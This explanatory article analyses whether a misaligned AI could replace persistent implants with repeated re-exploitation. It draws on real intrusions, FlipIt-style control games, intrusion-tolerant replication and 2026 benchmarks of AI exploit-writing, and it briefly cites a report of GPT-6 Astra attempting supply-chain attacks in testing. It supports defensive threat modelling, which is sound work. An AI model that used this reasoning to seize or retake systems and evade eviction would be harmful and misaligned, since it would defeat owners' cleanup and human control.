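# Repeated re-exploitation as a substitute for durable persistence

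## What persistence is and what re-entry would replace

In computer security, persistence is an intruder's ability to keep access to a system through reboots, patches and cleanup without breaking in again. An intruder usually gets it by leaving an implant, which can be a hidden program or just an altered setting, such as a new account or an extra line in the list of things a machine runs at startup. In MITRE ATT&CK, the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, persistence includes any access, action or configuration change that keeps a foothold across restarts and changed passwords.

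An intruder without persistence who loses access to a machine can still break in again. Some networks of hijacked devices already survive this way. Scenarios in which a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals that its developers did not intend) seizes computers mostly assume that it stays in them after the owners clean up. But an AI that could find flaws and turn them into working attacks within hours might have little use for implants, because it could retake a lost machine by the next day.

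### One intrusion, step by step

By late September 2025, a state-sponsored group controlled a US federal agency's Cisco firewall, a device that filters traffic between the agency's network and the internet. The group probably got in through two vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let an outsider do something its maker never intended. According to Cisco (2026), one gave unauthorised access to the firewall's remote-login service and the other let an attacker run code on the device. An exploit is a program or input that makes use of a vulnerability.

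Cisco had no fix when the attacks began, so the flaws were zero-days. People use that term loosely. The *zero day attack* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the attack by whether the flaw was previously unknown, while CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three common meanings of "zero-day attack" alone. For defenders trying to get an intruder out, the useful meaning is a vulnerability attacked before its maker has a fix, because they need to know whether there is anything to install.

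A patch came out that September. *ED 25-03*, a 25 September emergency directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave civilian agencies until the end of the next day to install it on this type of firewall. The two flaws were now n-days, which are vulnerabilities that have been disclosed or patched but can still be exploited wherever the patch hasn't been installed.

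CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls* reports that the intruders first installed an implant called Line Viper, which gave them access to the device's configuration, encryption keys and credentials. They added a second implant, Firestarter, before the agency patched the firewall. When the firewall starts to shut down, Firestarter copies itself to another place on the device and edits the startup list so that it launches again. The patch fixed the flaws but did not remove Firestarter, and in March 2026, nearly six months after the break-in, the group used it to reinstall Line Viper. CISA (2026) says Firestarter lets attackers "re-access compromised devices without re-exploiting vulnerabilities".

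Eviction happens when defenders end an intruder's access by rebooting, reinstalling, patching or changing credentials. By this definition, the September patch evicted no one. Cisco advises wiping and reinstalling a compromised firewall and replacing every password, certificate and key, because an intruder may have copied them. Firestarter survives an ordinary reboot. Pulling the power cord removes it, but Cisco advises against relying on that because it can corrupt the disk.

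### Why an AI might skip the implant

Re-entry means regaining access after an eviction. The case that an AI would prefer it to persistence rests on reasoning more than on any observed choice, and it starts from the fact that implants can reveal the intruder. CISA found the Firestarter implant after its network monitoring picked up suspicious connections on the agency's firewall. After this one discovery, CISA and its British counterpart published an analysis of the implant, and federal civilian agencies had until the following day to submit memory snapshots from their Cisco firewalls. If an intruder has planted the same implant in many places, defenders who find one copy can look for the rest.

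Durable implants are also hard to build, because each has to survive cleanup on a particular kind of hardware. In the same campaign, the attackers altered the read-only memory of older Cisco firewalls, and that change survived reboots and upgrades. CISA noted that Secure Boot, which checks the integrity of a machine's startup code, would detect the same alteration on the newer Firepower models. Firestarter persists by a different mechanism, which Cisco has since released software to address. An intruder who doesn't try to survive a reinstallation doesn't have to keep developing new ways to persist as vendors block the old ones.

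The drawback of re-entry is that it leaves gaps in access. Between an eviction and the next successful entry, the intruder has no control of the machine, whatever it was running there stops, and the owner has time to move data or unplug the machine. Each entry also gives defenders a new chance to detect the intruder, and they look harder after an eviction. Detection can lose the intruder more than that one machine, because it can burn the exploit, meaning that defenders notice it and fix or block the flaw, so it is no longer useful. If the fix comes from the software's maker, it reaches other customers too.

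Re-entry also requires the attacker to keep an operating base, the machines it works from, so that it can try again. A human crew relies on its own computers and knowledge, which a victim's cleanup doesn't touch. But if an AI runs only on the machines it has seized, cleaning them removes the AI along with its access. Re-entry can therefore replace persistence on the targets only if the AI has somewhere else to run. It might rent other machines or occupy them by stealth, but if it relies on stealth, it still needs persistence there.

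Human intruders who could have relied on re-entry have mostly not done so. The group behind Firestarter had two working zero-days and installed an implant anyway. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the incidents that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, says that espionage groups optimise for "extreme persistence". The median time such intruders spent inside a network was 122 days, against 14 days across all cases, and one family of implants, Brickstorm, reached nearly 400 days. This is decent evidence that implants are the better choice for people who can write exploits but need a lot of effort for each one. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who can produce exploits easily. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, so these choices reflect how much effort exploits take humans.

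### Returning to what?

"It could just break back in" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The most demanding claim is that an intruder can return to the same machine. To do that, the intruder has to find a flaw in whatever the owner puts back after cleanup, which may be newer software with fewer services exposed. The owner can also choose not to put anything back, and no exploit, however quickly written, can regain a device that is off the network. CISA's directive, for example, gave agencies until 30 September 2025 to permanently disconnect Cisco firewalls whose support was about to end.

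Returning to the same organisation is easier than returning to the same machine, because an organisation has many machines and an intruder may be able to use any of them. An intrusion at MITRE illustrates the difference. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) describes how an intruder entered one of MITRE's research networks through two zero-days in an Ivanti remote-login product. The intruder then used hijacked sessions and a compromised administrator account to reach the servers that host the network's virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one). There it set up its own virtual machines, which did not appear in the management console's inventory, and changed a startup script so that they would relaunch. The Ivanti flaws became public on 10 January 2024, but MITRE discovered the intrusion only in April, as SecurityWeek reported. Removing only the Ivanti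 device would have left the intruder in the organisation.

That intruder never left, so it didn't need to get back in. The same layout also helps an intruder that has been evicted, which can try a different server or a different person. Exploits began 32% of the intrusions in Kutscher's figures, and voice phishing, in which the attacker talks someone into granting access by phone, began 11%.

The least demanding claim is only about the total number of machines an attacker controls. An attacker that loses a hundred machines a day and captures a hundred others keeps its total steady without returning to any of the machines it lost. That may be enough if it wants computing power or many addresses to attack from, but it doesn't help if it wants to keep control of a particular laboratory or bank. A worm that keeps its numbers up by infecting new machines is therefore good evidence about totals,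 but almost no evidence about whether an attacker could retake a chosen target that its owner has just cleaned.

### Fresh exploits and leftovers

Returns also differ in what the intruder uses to get back in. In 2020 CISA investigated break-ins through a flaw in Pulse Secure's remote-login devices that let outsiders read files, including passwords. The maker had released a patch in April 2019, but CISA's *Continued Threat Actor Exploitation Post Pulse Secure VPN Patching* reports that intruders used stolen passwords months after victims had installed the patch. They no longer needed an exploit because they could log in like employees, which is also why conventional antivirus tools did not detect them. One intruder still failed 30 times to get further into a victim's network and then tried to sell the stolen credentials, though it did plant ransomware at hospitals and US government bodies.

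In this kind of re-entry, the intruder uses stolen credentials or a known flaw that the owner has still not patched. It reflects how thorough the cleanup was and has little to do with skill at writing exploits. CISA's remedy was to change the passwords of all accounts. The Firestarter intruders also had the means to return this way. The Record notes that Line Viper exposed administrative credentials and private keys, and that the group used federal accounts that were no longer active but still existed. Wiping the firewall but keeping the old keys would have left them a way back in.

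Re-entry by fresh exploit uses a flaw that the defender could not have known about during the cleanup. Only this kind of re-entry tests whether fast exploit-writing can replace persistence, because only here has the defender done everything possible at the time and still lost the system. The flaw can be an n-day. Suppose an owner reinstalls a server on Monday with every available patch, a new flaw becomes public on Wednesday, and the intruder uses it on Thursday before the owner has installed the patch. The owner could not have fixed that flaw during Monday's cleanup.

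| What the intruder uses after the cleanup | How it counts |
|---|---|
| An implant that survived | Persistence: no eviction took place |
| A password or key copied earlier | Re-entry by leftovers |
| A flaw with a patch that the owner has not installed | Re-entry by leftovers |
| A flaw disclosed after the cleanup, before the owner installs the patch | Re-entry by fresh exploit |
| A zero-day that defenders have not discovered | Re-entry by fresh exploit |

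Opportunities like Wednesday's depend on which of two intervals is shorter. Time to exploit is the number of days from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. Patch deployment time is the number of days from a patch's release to its installation on a given share of the affected systems. If AI cuts time to exploit to hours while patch deployment still takes weeks, each new disclosure leaves even a diligently cleaned system open to attack for a period, and the attacker doesn't need to discover any new flaws itself.

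The last row of the table can include the zero-day from the first break-in, if nobody has identified it. Kutscher points out that when intruders stay for nearly 400 days and the victim keeps logs for 90, the victim cannot tell how they got in. The victim may then restore the system with the same vulnerability.

### What to measure

How well re-entry would work depends on how long the intruder holds a system each time, how long the intruder takes to get back in, how many exploits each return uses up, and how much harder each return is than the last.

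Time held and time to return together determine the share of time in control, which is the fraction of a period during which the intruder controls the system. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, uses this fraction to score FlipIt, a game in which an attacker and a defender repeatedly take a resource from each other and each move lowers the mover's score. The resource can be anything from a single password to an entire infrastructure, so the same measure applies to a machine or an organisation.

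As a rough estimate, suppose an intruder holds a system for Mandiant's median of 14 days and needs one day to return. It then controls the system 14 days out of every 15, or 93% of the time, and has to break in about 24 times a year. If returning takes 14 days, it controls the system only half the time. With the espionage median of 122 days and a one-day return, it has to break in only about three times a year. If every entry uses up an exploit, an attacker with poor stealth would need far more exploits than one that hides well, but an exploit that nobody notices can be reused.

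These numbers probably overstate how well the intruder would do. Mandiant's medians come largely from victims who did not know about the intrusion, and an owner who has just evicted an intruder will be watching for the next attempt. The basic form of FlipIt also assumes that the tenth capture takes as much effort as the first. Real defenders patch, add monitoring and disconnect systems between rounds, although remembering the network's layout helps the intruder. If the intruder still holds the system for 14 days each time, but its first return takes one day and each later return takes twice as long as the one before, it controls the system 69% of the time over the first five rounds and under 7% over the next five.

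## Models of a system that changes hands again and again

### Time held and time to return

An intruder that relies on re-entry repeats one cycle. It holds the system, loses it, and spends some time getting back in. Call the mean time it holds the system H and the mean time it takes to return R. Over n cycles it controls the system for about nH days out of n(H + R), and the n cancels:

share of time in control = H / (H + R)

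Only the averages matter in the long run, so an intruder that always lasts 14 days does no better than one that alternates between lasting 1 day and 27 days.

The 93% estimated earlier assumes H = 14 days and R = 1 day. If the owner gets much better at detecting intruders and evicts this one after two hours, its share drops to 8%. Its ability to break in has not changed, since it still returns within a day.

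Faster exploit-writing shortens R, which helps an intruder that owners catch quickly far more than one that hides well. If the return takes an hour instead of a day, the 14-day intruder's share rises from 93% to 99.7%, and the two-hour intruder's rises from 8% to 67%. The two-hour intruder then has to break in about 2,900 times a year instead of about 340, and each entry gives the owner another chance to notice how the intruder gets in.

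The formula also depends on the intruder always getting back in eventually, but an owner may decide to leave the machine off the network. If owners do that after one eviction in twenty, an intruder that lasts 14 days at a time will get, on average, twenty spells in control, or 280 days in total, before losing access permanently.

### When each return is harder than the last

R may not stay the same from one cycle to the next. Suppose each return takes g times as long as the one before, so that the returns take R, gR, g²R and so on. After n cycles the intruder has held the system for nH days and spent R(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1) days getting back in. With g = 2, ten cycles give the 14-day intruder 140 days in control against 1,023 days of trying to return, a share of 12%. Smaller values of g are much kinder to it, at least for a while:

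| Growth factor g | Share over 10 cycles | Share over 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96% | 97% |
| 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 1.1 | 90% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 4% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.03% |

If g stays above 1, the share eventually falls towards zero, however fast the intruder was at the start. A faster start also helps little when g is high. When g is 2, an intruder that starts ten times as fast gains only about three extra cycles before its wait is as long as the slower one's was at the start. When g is 1.1, it gains 24 cycles, or about eleven months in control at 14 days each. So the case for re-entry depends on g at least as much as on how quickly an AI can write an exploit.

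The value of g rises if owners strengthen their defences after each eviction and falls if the intruder's tools improve between rounds. The time held can also change. If each spell in control lasts half as long as the one before, an intruder whose first spell lasts 14 days never gets more than 28 days in total, even if it returns instantly every time.

### FlipIt

The formula treats H and R as given, but both sides choose how much effort to put in. FlipIt, the game that Bowers and colleagues used to score attackers and defenders, models that choice. Researchers at the security company RSA, which intruders breached in 2011, developed it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which each player has a button and a light. Pressing the button always gives that player control of the resource, and the light flashes only if the other player had control until then. Neither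 player can see the other's panel, so the only way to find out who is in control is to press, and every press lowers the player's score, even if that player already had control.

For a single computer, the attacker's move might be an exploit and the defender's a reinstallation. For a whole organisation, the attacker's move is an intrusion campaign, and the defender's is to clean every machine and reset every password. A player's payoff is its share of time in control minus what it spends on moves per unit of time, with that spending converted into time in control. If using an exploit costs an intruder $2,000 and a day's control is worth $2,000 to it, each use counts as one day of control.

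The simplest strategy is periodic play, in which a player first moves at a random time and then at fixed intervals. The defender moves every D days at a cost of d per move, and the attacker moves every A days at a cost of a per move. If the defender moves more often, the attacker moves in any given gap between two defender moves with probability D/A. When it does, it holds the system for half the gap on average, so its share of the time is D/(2A). If the attacker moves more often, the same reasoning gives the defender a share of A/(2D).

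| | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Defender moves more often | D/(2A) − a/A | 1 − D/(2A) − d/D |
| Attacker moves more often | 1 − A/(2D) − a/A | A/(2D) − d/D |

Suppose the owner resets a machine every 10 days, and each break-in takes the attacker effort worth one day of holding the machine. The attacker's payoff is the fraction of time it holds the machine minus the effort it spends per day. If it breaks in every 20 days, it holds the machine 25% of the time, for a payoff of 0.20. Breaking in every two days raises its share to 90%, but the effort subtracts 0.50, which leaves a payoff of 0.40. The payoff is highest when the interval between break-ins is √(2aD), where a is the effort per break-in and D is the interval between resets, both in days. Here that interval is about 4.5 days, which gives the attacker the machine 78% of the time and a payoff of 0.55.

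If better tools cut the cost of a break-in tenfold, the attacker should move about every 1.4 days, and its share of the time rises to 93%. The owner's share falls by a factor of only about three, from 22% to 7%, because it varies with the square root of the break-in cost.

The owner would not keep to the same schedule, so the paper also works out the Nash equilibrium, the pair of schedules where neither player can do better by changing its own. The player whose moves cost more always gets a payoff of zero. In one of the paper's examples, a reset costs 1 and a break-in costs 1.5. With time measured in days, the defender resets every 3 days and the attacker breaks in every 4.5 days. The attacker then holds the system a third of the time, which just covers its costs. If a break-in instead cost a tenth as much as a reset, the attacker would hold the system 95% of the time. Only the ratio between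 the two costs matters in this model, so an AI that lowers the cost of break-ins gains nothing if the cost of resets falls at the same rate.

### When the attacker gives up

A defender can also reset a machine so often that the attacker's best choice is to stop attacking. An attacker that cannot see the resets controls the machine, on average, for at most half the time between two of them. Attacking therefore loses on average when D < 2a, where D is the time between resets and a is the amount of control time worth as much as the resources a break-in uses. If a is one day, the defender has to reset the machine more often than every two days.

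That assumes the attacker moves blindly, but an evicted intruder can usually tell it has been evicted, because its connection goes dead or, in an example from van Dijk and colleagues, a stolen password stops working. An attacker that learns when the last reset happened, and knows that resets come at fixed intervals, can break in immediately after each one and keep control until the next. To deter it, the defender has to reset at intervals shorter than a, twice as often as against a blind attacker. Any slower fixed schedule leaves the attacker in control almost all the time.

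The defender can respond by resetting at random. If the chance of a reset in the next hour is the same no matter how long ago the last one was, the attacker can't use the time of the last reset to predict the next. The attacker gives up against such a schedule once the mean gap between resets is a or less. The paper proves that if a reset costs less than about 85% as much as a break-in, the defender's best schedule of this kind is one that drives the attacker out.

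In the paper's simulations, a fixed pause followed by a random wait did better still, raising the defender's payoff by between 15% and 140%. But this did not help much when break-ins had a low cost. When a break-in cost half as much as a reset, the defender's payoff was 0.08 and the attacker's was 0.75.

Under these thresholds, if an AI reduces the time in control that an attacker needs to justify a break-in from one day to 2.4 hours, an owner who wants to drive the attacker off has to reset at least every 2.4 hours on average. The FlipIt researchers see promise in virtual machines, which an owner can rebuild from a clean image much more easily than a physical computer. An owner could probably rebuild a group of web servers several times a day, but not a firewall like the one in the Firestarter case, because each reset requires wiping it and replacing every password and key.

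In FlipIt a move takes effect at once, whereas a real intruder needs time to get back in. Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* extends FlipIt by giving the attacker a search of random length. Even a fixed delay connects the game to H and R. If the owner resets a machine every D days and the intruder needs R days to return each time, the intruder holds the machine for D − R days between resets, or 1 − R/D of the time. With a one-day return, the intruder has control 86% of the time under weekly resets and none of the time under daily resets. With a one-hour return, it still has control 96% of the time under daily resets, and the owner has to reset hourly to keep it out.

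### All of the machines, or any one of them

*FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends the game from one system to several. To succeed, the attacker must control every resource at the same time in the AND model, but only one of them in the OR model.

If both sides move at random times and treat each machine separately, the attacker holds a given machine for a fraction of the time equal to its rate of moves divided by the sum of both players' rates. This equals H/(H + R), because a defender that moves once every 14 days on average gives the attacker a mean hold of 14 days. The fraction of time the attacker holds all the machines at once is the product of the fractions for each machine.

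Ten independent systems, each held 93% of the time, are all held at once only about half the time. To hold all ten together 93% of the time, an intruder with 14-day holds would need to hold each one 99.3% of the time, which means regaining access within about two hours and twenty minutes of losing it instead of within a day. That is a severe condition for a plan that requires, for example, control of every backup site at the same moment.

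The OR rule favours the attacker. The two-hour intruder holds a given machine only 8% of the time, but it holds at least one of ten such machines 55% of the time. With a hundred machines, it almost always holds at least one. An attacker that cannot keep any particular machine for long can therefore be present in a large organisation almost permanently, provided the machines are interchangeable for its purposes.

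The two rules also call for opposite defences. If the attacker needs all the machines, Laszka and colleagues advise the defender to reset them at different times, because one clean machine is enough to deny control. If the attacker needs only one, the defender should reset them all together, since otherwise some machine has always gone a while without a reset. For the two-hour intruder and ten machines, resetting them together cuts the intruder's presence from 55% to 45% of the time, a modest gain for taking all ten offline at once.

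The attacker can also coordinate, and in the AND model it does better by retaking all the systems in one sweep. In the example of ten systems with 14-day holds and one-day returns, this raises the share of time it holds all of them from 50% to 58%. The advantage grows with the number of systems, because that share shrinks exponentially as systems are added if the attacker retakes each one separately, but much more slowly if it retakes them together.

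Timing matters here as it does in the original game. In one numerical example with two resources, an attacker that knew how often the defender moved, but not when, got a payoff of 0.265 against random resets and 0.047 against regular ones. Regular schedules are also easier to run, but they do badly once the attacker can see when the last reset happened, as an intruder that has just lost its access usually can.

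The weakest assumption in these figures is that the machines are independent. Ten machines that run the same software share the same flaws, so an intruder may be able to take over all ten in an afternoon with one exploit, until a patch fixes the flaw they share. An intruder on one machine may also find passwords there for the next. The real share for "all ten" could therefore be well above or well below the product, depending on whether the common flaw is still open.

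### Resetting a machine to the same software

Researchers who design systems for power grids and other critical infrastructure have long studied this contest for control from the owner's side. They accept that some intrusions will succeed and try to keep the service working anyway. An intrusion-tolerant system runs several copies of a service, called replicas, which check one another's answers. The usual design needs 3f + 1 replicas to work correctly when f of them are faulty or compromised, so it needs four to tolerate one such replica and seven to tolerate two.

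An intrusion-tolerant system works correctly while at most f of its replicas are compromised, but with enough time an attacker will exceed that limit. The remedy is proactive recovery, in which each replica restarts from a clean copy on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects an intrusion. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues explain in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery* that such a system can survive any number of intrusions over its lifetime, as long as no more than f happen between resets. Its security then depends on how quickly the attacker can break in compared with how quickly the replicas restart.

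Their own addition lets the replicas trigger an early reset of one that behaves suspiciously. At least f + 1 replicas have to accuse it, so the f replicas an attacker may control cannot force resets of healthy ones. The system has to reserve time for early resets, which slows the scheduled ones. In a system of six replicas that allows for one compromised and one restarting, a full cycle of scheduled resets takes twice as long as it would without the reserved time.

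Replication without resets can make a system less dependable. Brandão and Bessani warn that when nobody detects the intrusions, the usual techniques may in some circumstances reduce the dependability they are meant to improve. Suppose a single machine under attack lasts 12 months on average. If an attacker works on four such machines at once, the first falls after 3 months on average and the second after another 4. A four-replica system can tolerate only one compromised replica, so it fails after 7 months on average, sooner than a single machine.

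Resets help much less if they bring back the same software. Garcia, Bessani and Neves (2011) point out in *Diverse OS Rejuvenation for Intrusion Tolerance* that the vulnerabilities stay the same after a reset, so the attacker can use what it has already learned to retake the machine quickly. Suppose an intruder took 60 days to find a flaw and write an exploit, and running the exploit again takes an hour. If the owner resets the machine every day to an identical copy, the intruder holds it for 23 hours out of 24 from then on. The growth factor here is far below 1, and this doesn't require AI, since a human crew with a script could do the same until someone finds and fixes the flaw.

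The same knowledge also carries over between machines. Garcia, Neves and Bessani (2012), in *DIVERSYS*, note that a flaw exploited in one replica is easy to exploit in similar ones, and propose running different operating systems on different replicas. The 2011 paper proposed changing the software after each recovery, so that the intruder returns to an unfamiliar machine. But the number of operating systems is limited, and an attacker could eventually prepare for all of them.

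In *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System*, Platania, Obenshain and colleagues get around this shortage with a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. At every reset, their compiler uses a random number to produce a new version of the service. It inserts instructions that do nothing, swaps others for equivalents, and rearranges how the program uses memory. The new version behaves the same as the old one, but an exploit that depends on a particular piece of code being in a particular place will probably fail on it. The intruder then has to write a new exploit or, for some flaws, adapt the old one. Changing the software at each reset therefore keeps R from collapsing after the first success.

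Each reset also prevents an intruder from using anything left over from an earlier break-in to get back in. The replica loads its operating system from a read-only disc, which an administrator occasionally replaces with a patched version. It then creates new cryptographic keys and uses a tamper-resistant chip to prove they are genuine. Once the other replicas accept the new keys, any keys the intruder copied earlier stop working.

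Platania and colleagues also modelled how long such a system would last, based on the number of replicas, the number of resets per day, and the strength of each replica, meaning the probability that it gets through a year uncompromised. Their main result is 95% confidence that the system survives 30 years, even when each restarting replica has to fetch a terabyte of data. Checking and copying that much data takes 8 hours and 41 minutes, which limits the system to two resets a day. At one reset a day, each replica needs a strength of only 0.54. In the model, the resets allow the system to last for decades even though each replica has almost even odds of being compromised within a year.

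The result is also fragile if attackers speed up. With seven replicas, the system fails when three are compromised at the same time. The daily chance of that rises roughly with the cube of the rate at which single replicas are compromised. If attackers break into each replica ten times as often, failure becomes about a thousand times as likely per day, and a system designed to last 30 years would probably last for months. Resetting replicas more often would recover some of that lifetime, but the terabyte of data limits how often they can be reset.

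A new version of the program does not remove the mistake in it either. Platania and colleagues acknowledge that their method does nothing against flaws in the protocol's design, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input. That attack works however the program is laid out in memory. Their calculation also assumes that each replica is compromised independently of the others, which depends on how much work it takes to adapt an exploit to a new version. An AI that could adapt one in minutes would erase much of the benefit of recompiling, although each reset would still evict it.

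### Exploits that wear out and defenders who learn

FlipThem and the model of replicas share basic FlipIt's assumption that later break-ins are as easy as the first. Van Dijk and colleagues know this is a simplification and list variants in which the cost of a move changes over time, players have a fixed budget, moves sometimes fail, or a player has to wait after each move, but they solve none of these. Later work has mostly kept the simplification. Jiao, Chen and Hong (2025), in *BG-FlipIn*, add a third player, an insider who may leak part of the resource to the attacker, but still give each side a constant cost per move.

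The growth factor can account for attempts that sometimes fail. If an attempt takes a day and succeeds half the time, the mean time to return is two days. If the chance of success falls by a tenth after every eviction, R grows by a factor of about 1.1 each time, and the attacker's share falls as in the table above, even though each attempt takes no longer. A defender could cause this by removing one way in after each incident, without resetting machines more often.

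The defender in FlipIt can change the timing of its resets but cannot make the next break-in harder. The theorems about timing cover only defenders that ignore what they find when they reset. Van Dijk and colleagues conjecture that a defender that uses what it finds can do strictly better against a well-informed attacker. Real owners learn more from an intrusion than its date, so the model probably overstates how well an attacker would do against them.

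The models also leave out burned exploits, which could make a fast attacker run out of exploits sooner than a slow one. Van Dijk and colleagues sketch a variant that comes close to this problem, in which the attacker chooses between a published exploit and a zero-day, and the defender between patching and reinstalling. The published exploit costs less but works only if the defender's last move was a patch. The zero-day always works, no matter how often it has been used, so an attacker with one would never need a second.

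## Tests of how fast AI systems write exploits

In the models above, the modeller chooses how long an intruder needs to return. Tests published in 2026 measured part of this time. They cover three tasks: turning a published patch into an exploit, finding and exploiting an unreported flaw, and carrying an intrusion through a whole network. Most use agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. The model that appears most often is Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers because it was so good at attacking software.

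### From a published patch to a working exploit

A patch helps attackers as well as owners, because anyone can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch. That comparison used to take specialists days or weeks.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an experiment by Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at Cloudflare. With a language model's help, he turned a set of security patches for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit in half an hour. He tried it only on a test application on his own machine, and it could only take the application offline. An evicted intruder could not use such an exploit to return, because it gives no control over the target. Anand thought the flaw might allow more with further work, which he did not do.

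The Drupal case is closer to re-entry, because the flaw let strangers attack a website over the internet without logging in. Drupal is software that runs the websites of many large organisations. Its maintainers released the patch on 20 May 2026, after giving more than 48 hours' notice. In *The Death of Patch-First*, researchers at the security firm Miggo report that they told Claude to watch for the release and went out to dinner. Claude noticed the patch, identified the relevant change and set up an unpatched copy of Drupal to attack. The exploit worked 51 minutes after the patch appeared and cost less than $10 in model fees. A researcher had to step in when the attempts kept failing because of a syntax problem, and The DropTimes' *Miggo Reports 51-Minute AI Exploit Test for Drupal CVE-2026-9082* also notes that the process was not fully automated.

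The exploit read the administrator's scrambled password out of the test copy's database. Miggo also claims in its timeline that the exploit could run code on the server, but the steps in the write-up show only data theft. The firm sells protection for the period before owners can patch, so it has a commercial interest in alarming numbers. Still, its timeline lists an exploit by somebody else on the code-sharing site GitHub by the next morning.

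People chose to write up these two successes, which don't show how often such attempts fail. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic counted failures as well as successes. They tested the company's models on 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Each model received the code change, the severity rating and copies of the software from before and after the patch, but had no internet access or human help. An exploit counted only if it read a secret that the software should have kept out of reach and failed on the patched copy.

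Mythos Preview succeeded with 8 of the 18 patches. The first exploit took just under an hour, and it had all eight within roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, the best of Anthropic's other models in the test, managed two. These times are somewhat optimistic, because Xiao and colleagues ran three attempts at each stage and used the fastest. The models also attacked the Firefox component by itself, so they didn't have to get past the rest of the browser's protections, as a real attacker would.

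Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and the median gap for these patches was 19 days. Even an owner who installs every update on release day is exposed throughout that gap, and a break-in during it would be re-entry by fresh exploit.

The same group tested models on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, for which Microsoft publishes no source code. Mythos Preview produced eight full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and no other model produced any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those and fully exploited at least one. However, all 21 flaws let someone with an ordinary account on a machine become its administrator, and an intruder that the owner has just removed has no such account unless it kept a stolen password.

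Two months earlier, Anthropic had published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, in which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and, without help, wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Letting the model choose is realistic, since an attacker can also skip the hard ones. But these exploits have the same limit, because they too start from an account on the machine.

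ExploitBench is an outside test of this skill, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd from 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview ran its own code using 21 of the flaws, and that no other model did so with any of them in the benchmark's standard set-up. To reach the top tiers, an exploit has to work repeatedly while the layout of the program's memory changes at random. This is a mild version of what Platania and colleagues do to a system at each reset, and Mythos Preview coped with it about half the time. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's makers, who verified the results.

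By September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra, its newest model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that this score combines five attempts at each flaw, and that the agent receives the patch and debugging tools. OpenAI also suspected that some of the older flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the published figures. Familiarity may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may also be harder.

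The best models can exploit roughly 40% of recent flaws. For re-entry, this success rate matters more than the hour or so a model takes to write an exploit. Suppose an owner has cleaned up thoroughly and exposes one product to the internet, and a serious flaw in it becomes public every 30 days on average. If the intruder's AI can exploit 40% of those flaws, the intruder waits 75 days on average for a usable one. An intruder who keeps access for 14 days each time then controls the system about 16% of the time, and whether the AI needs an hour or a day to write the exploit makes almost no difference. If the owner exposes ten such products, the wait falls to 7.5 days and the intruder's share of the time rises to 65%. Both shares would be lower if the owner sometimes patched a flaw before the intruder exploited it.

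### Finding a flaw that nobody has reported

An attacker that can find vulnerabilities itself doesn't have to wait for others to disclose them. Carlini and colleagues tested whether Mythos Preview could do this by putting a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asking the model to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, beginning with the files the model had rated most promising. A final copy checked whether each reported vulnerability was real and worth attention.

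The result most relevant to re-entry involves a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. In several hours, and with no human help after the first request, Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet complete control of a machine running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. An outside company had previously got Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

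Mythos Preview did much less well on Linux. It found a number of kernel flaws, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a remote break-in. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defences. The Linux exploits that did work again required an account on the machine. In a broader trial, the model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. It took over the running program in ten cases, or about one attempt in 700.

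The costs vary as much as the results. A thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a flaw that only lets an attacker crash a machine. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

In a different kind of test, Anthropic had its models write exploits for a set of flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a rerun of the same experiment. This is a large jump in exploit-writing, but the test doesn't measure how well the models find flaws, because these had already been found and Mozilla had patched them.

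Outsiders can check little of what the company says about undisclosed flaws. Carlini and colleagues held back the details because fewer than 1% of the flaws had a full patch when the report came out. For some flaws, they published cryptographic fingerprints of the withheld documents, which will let others confirm later that the documents existed in April.

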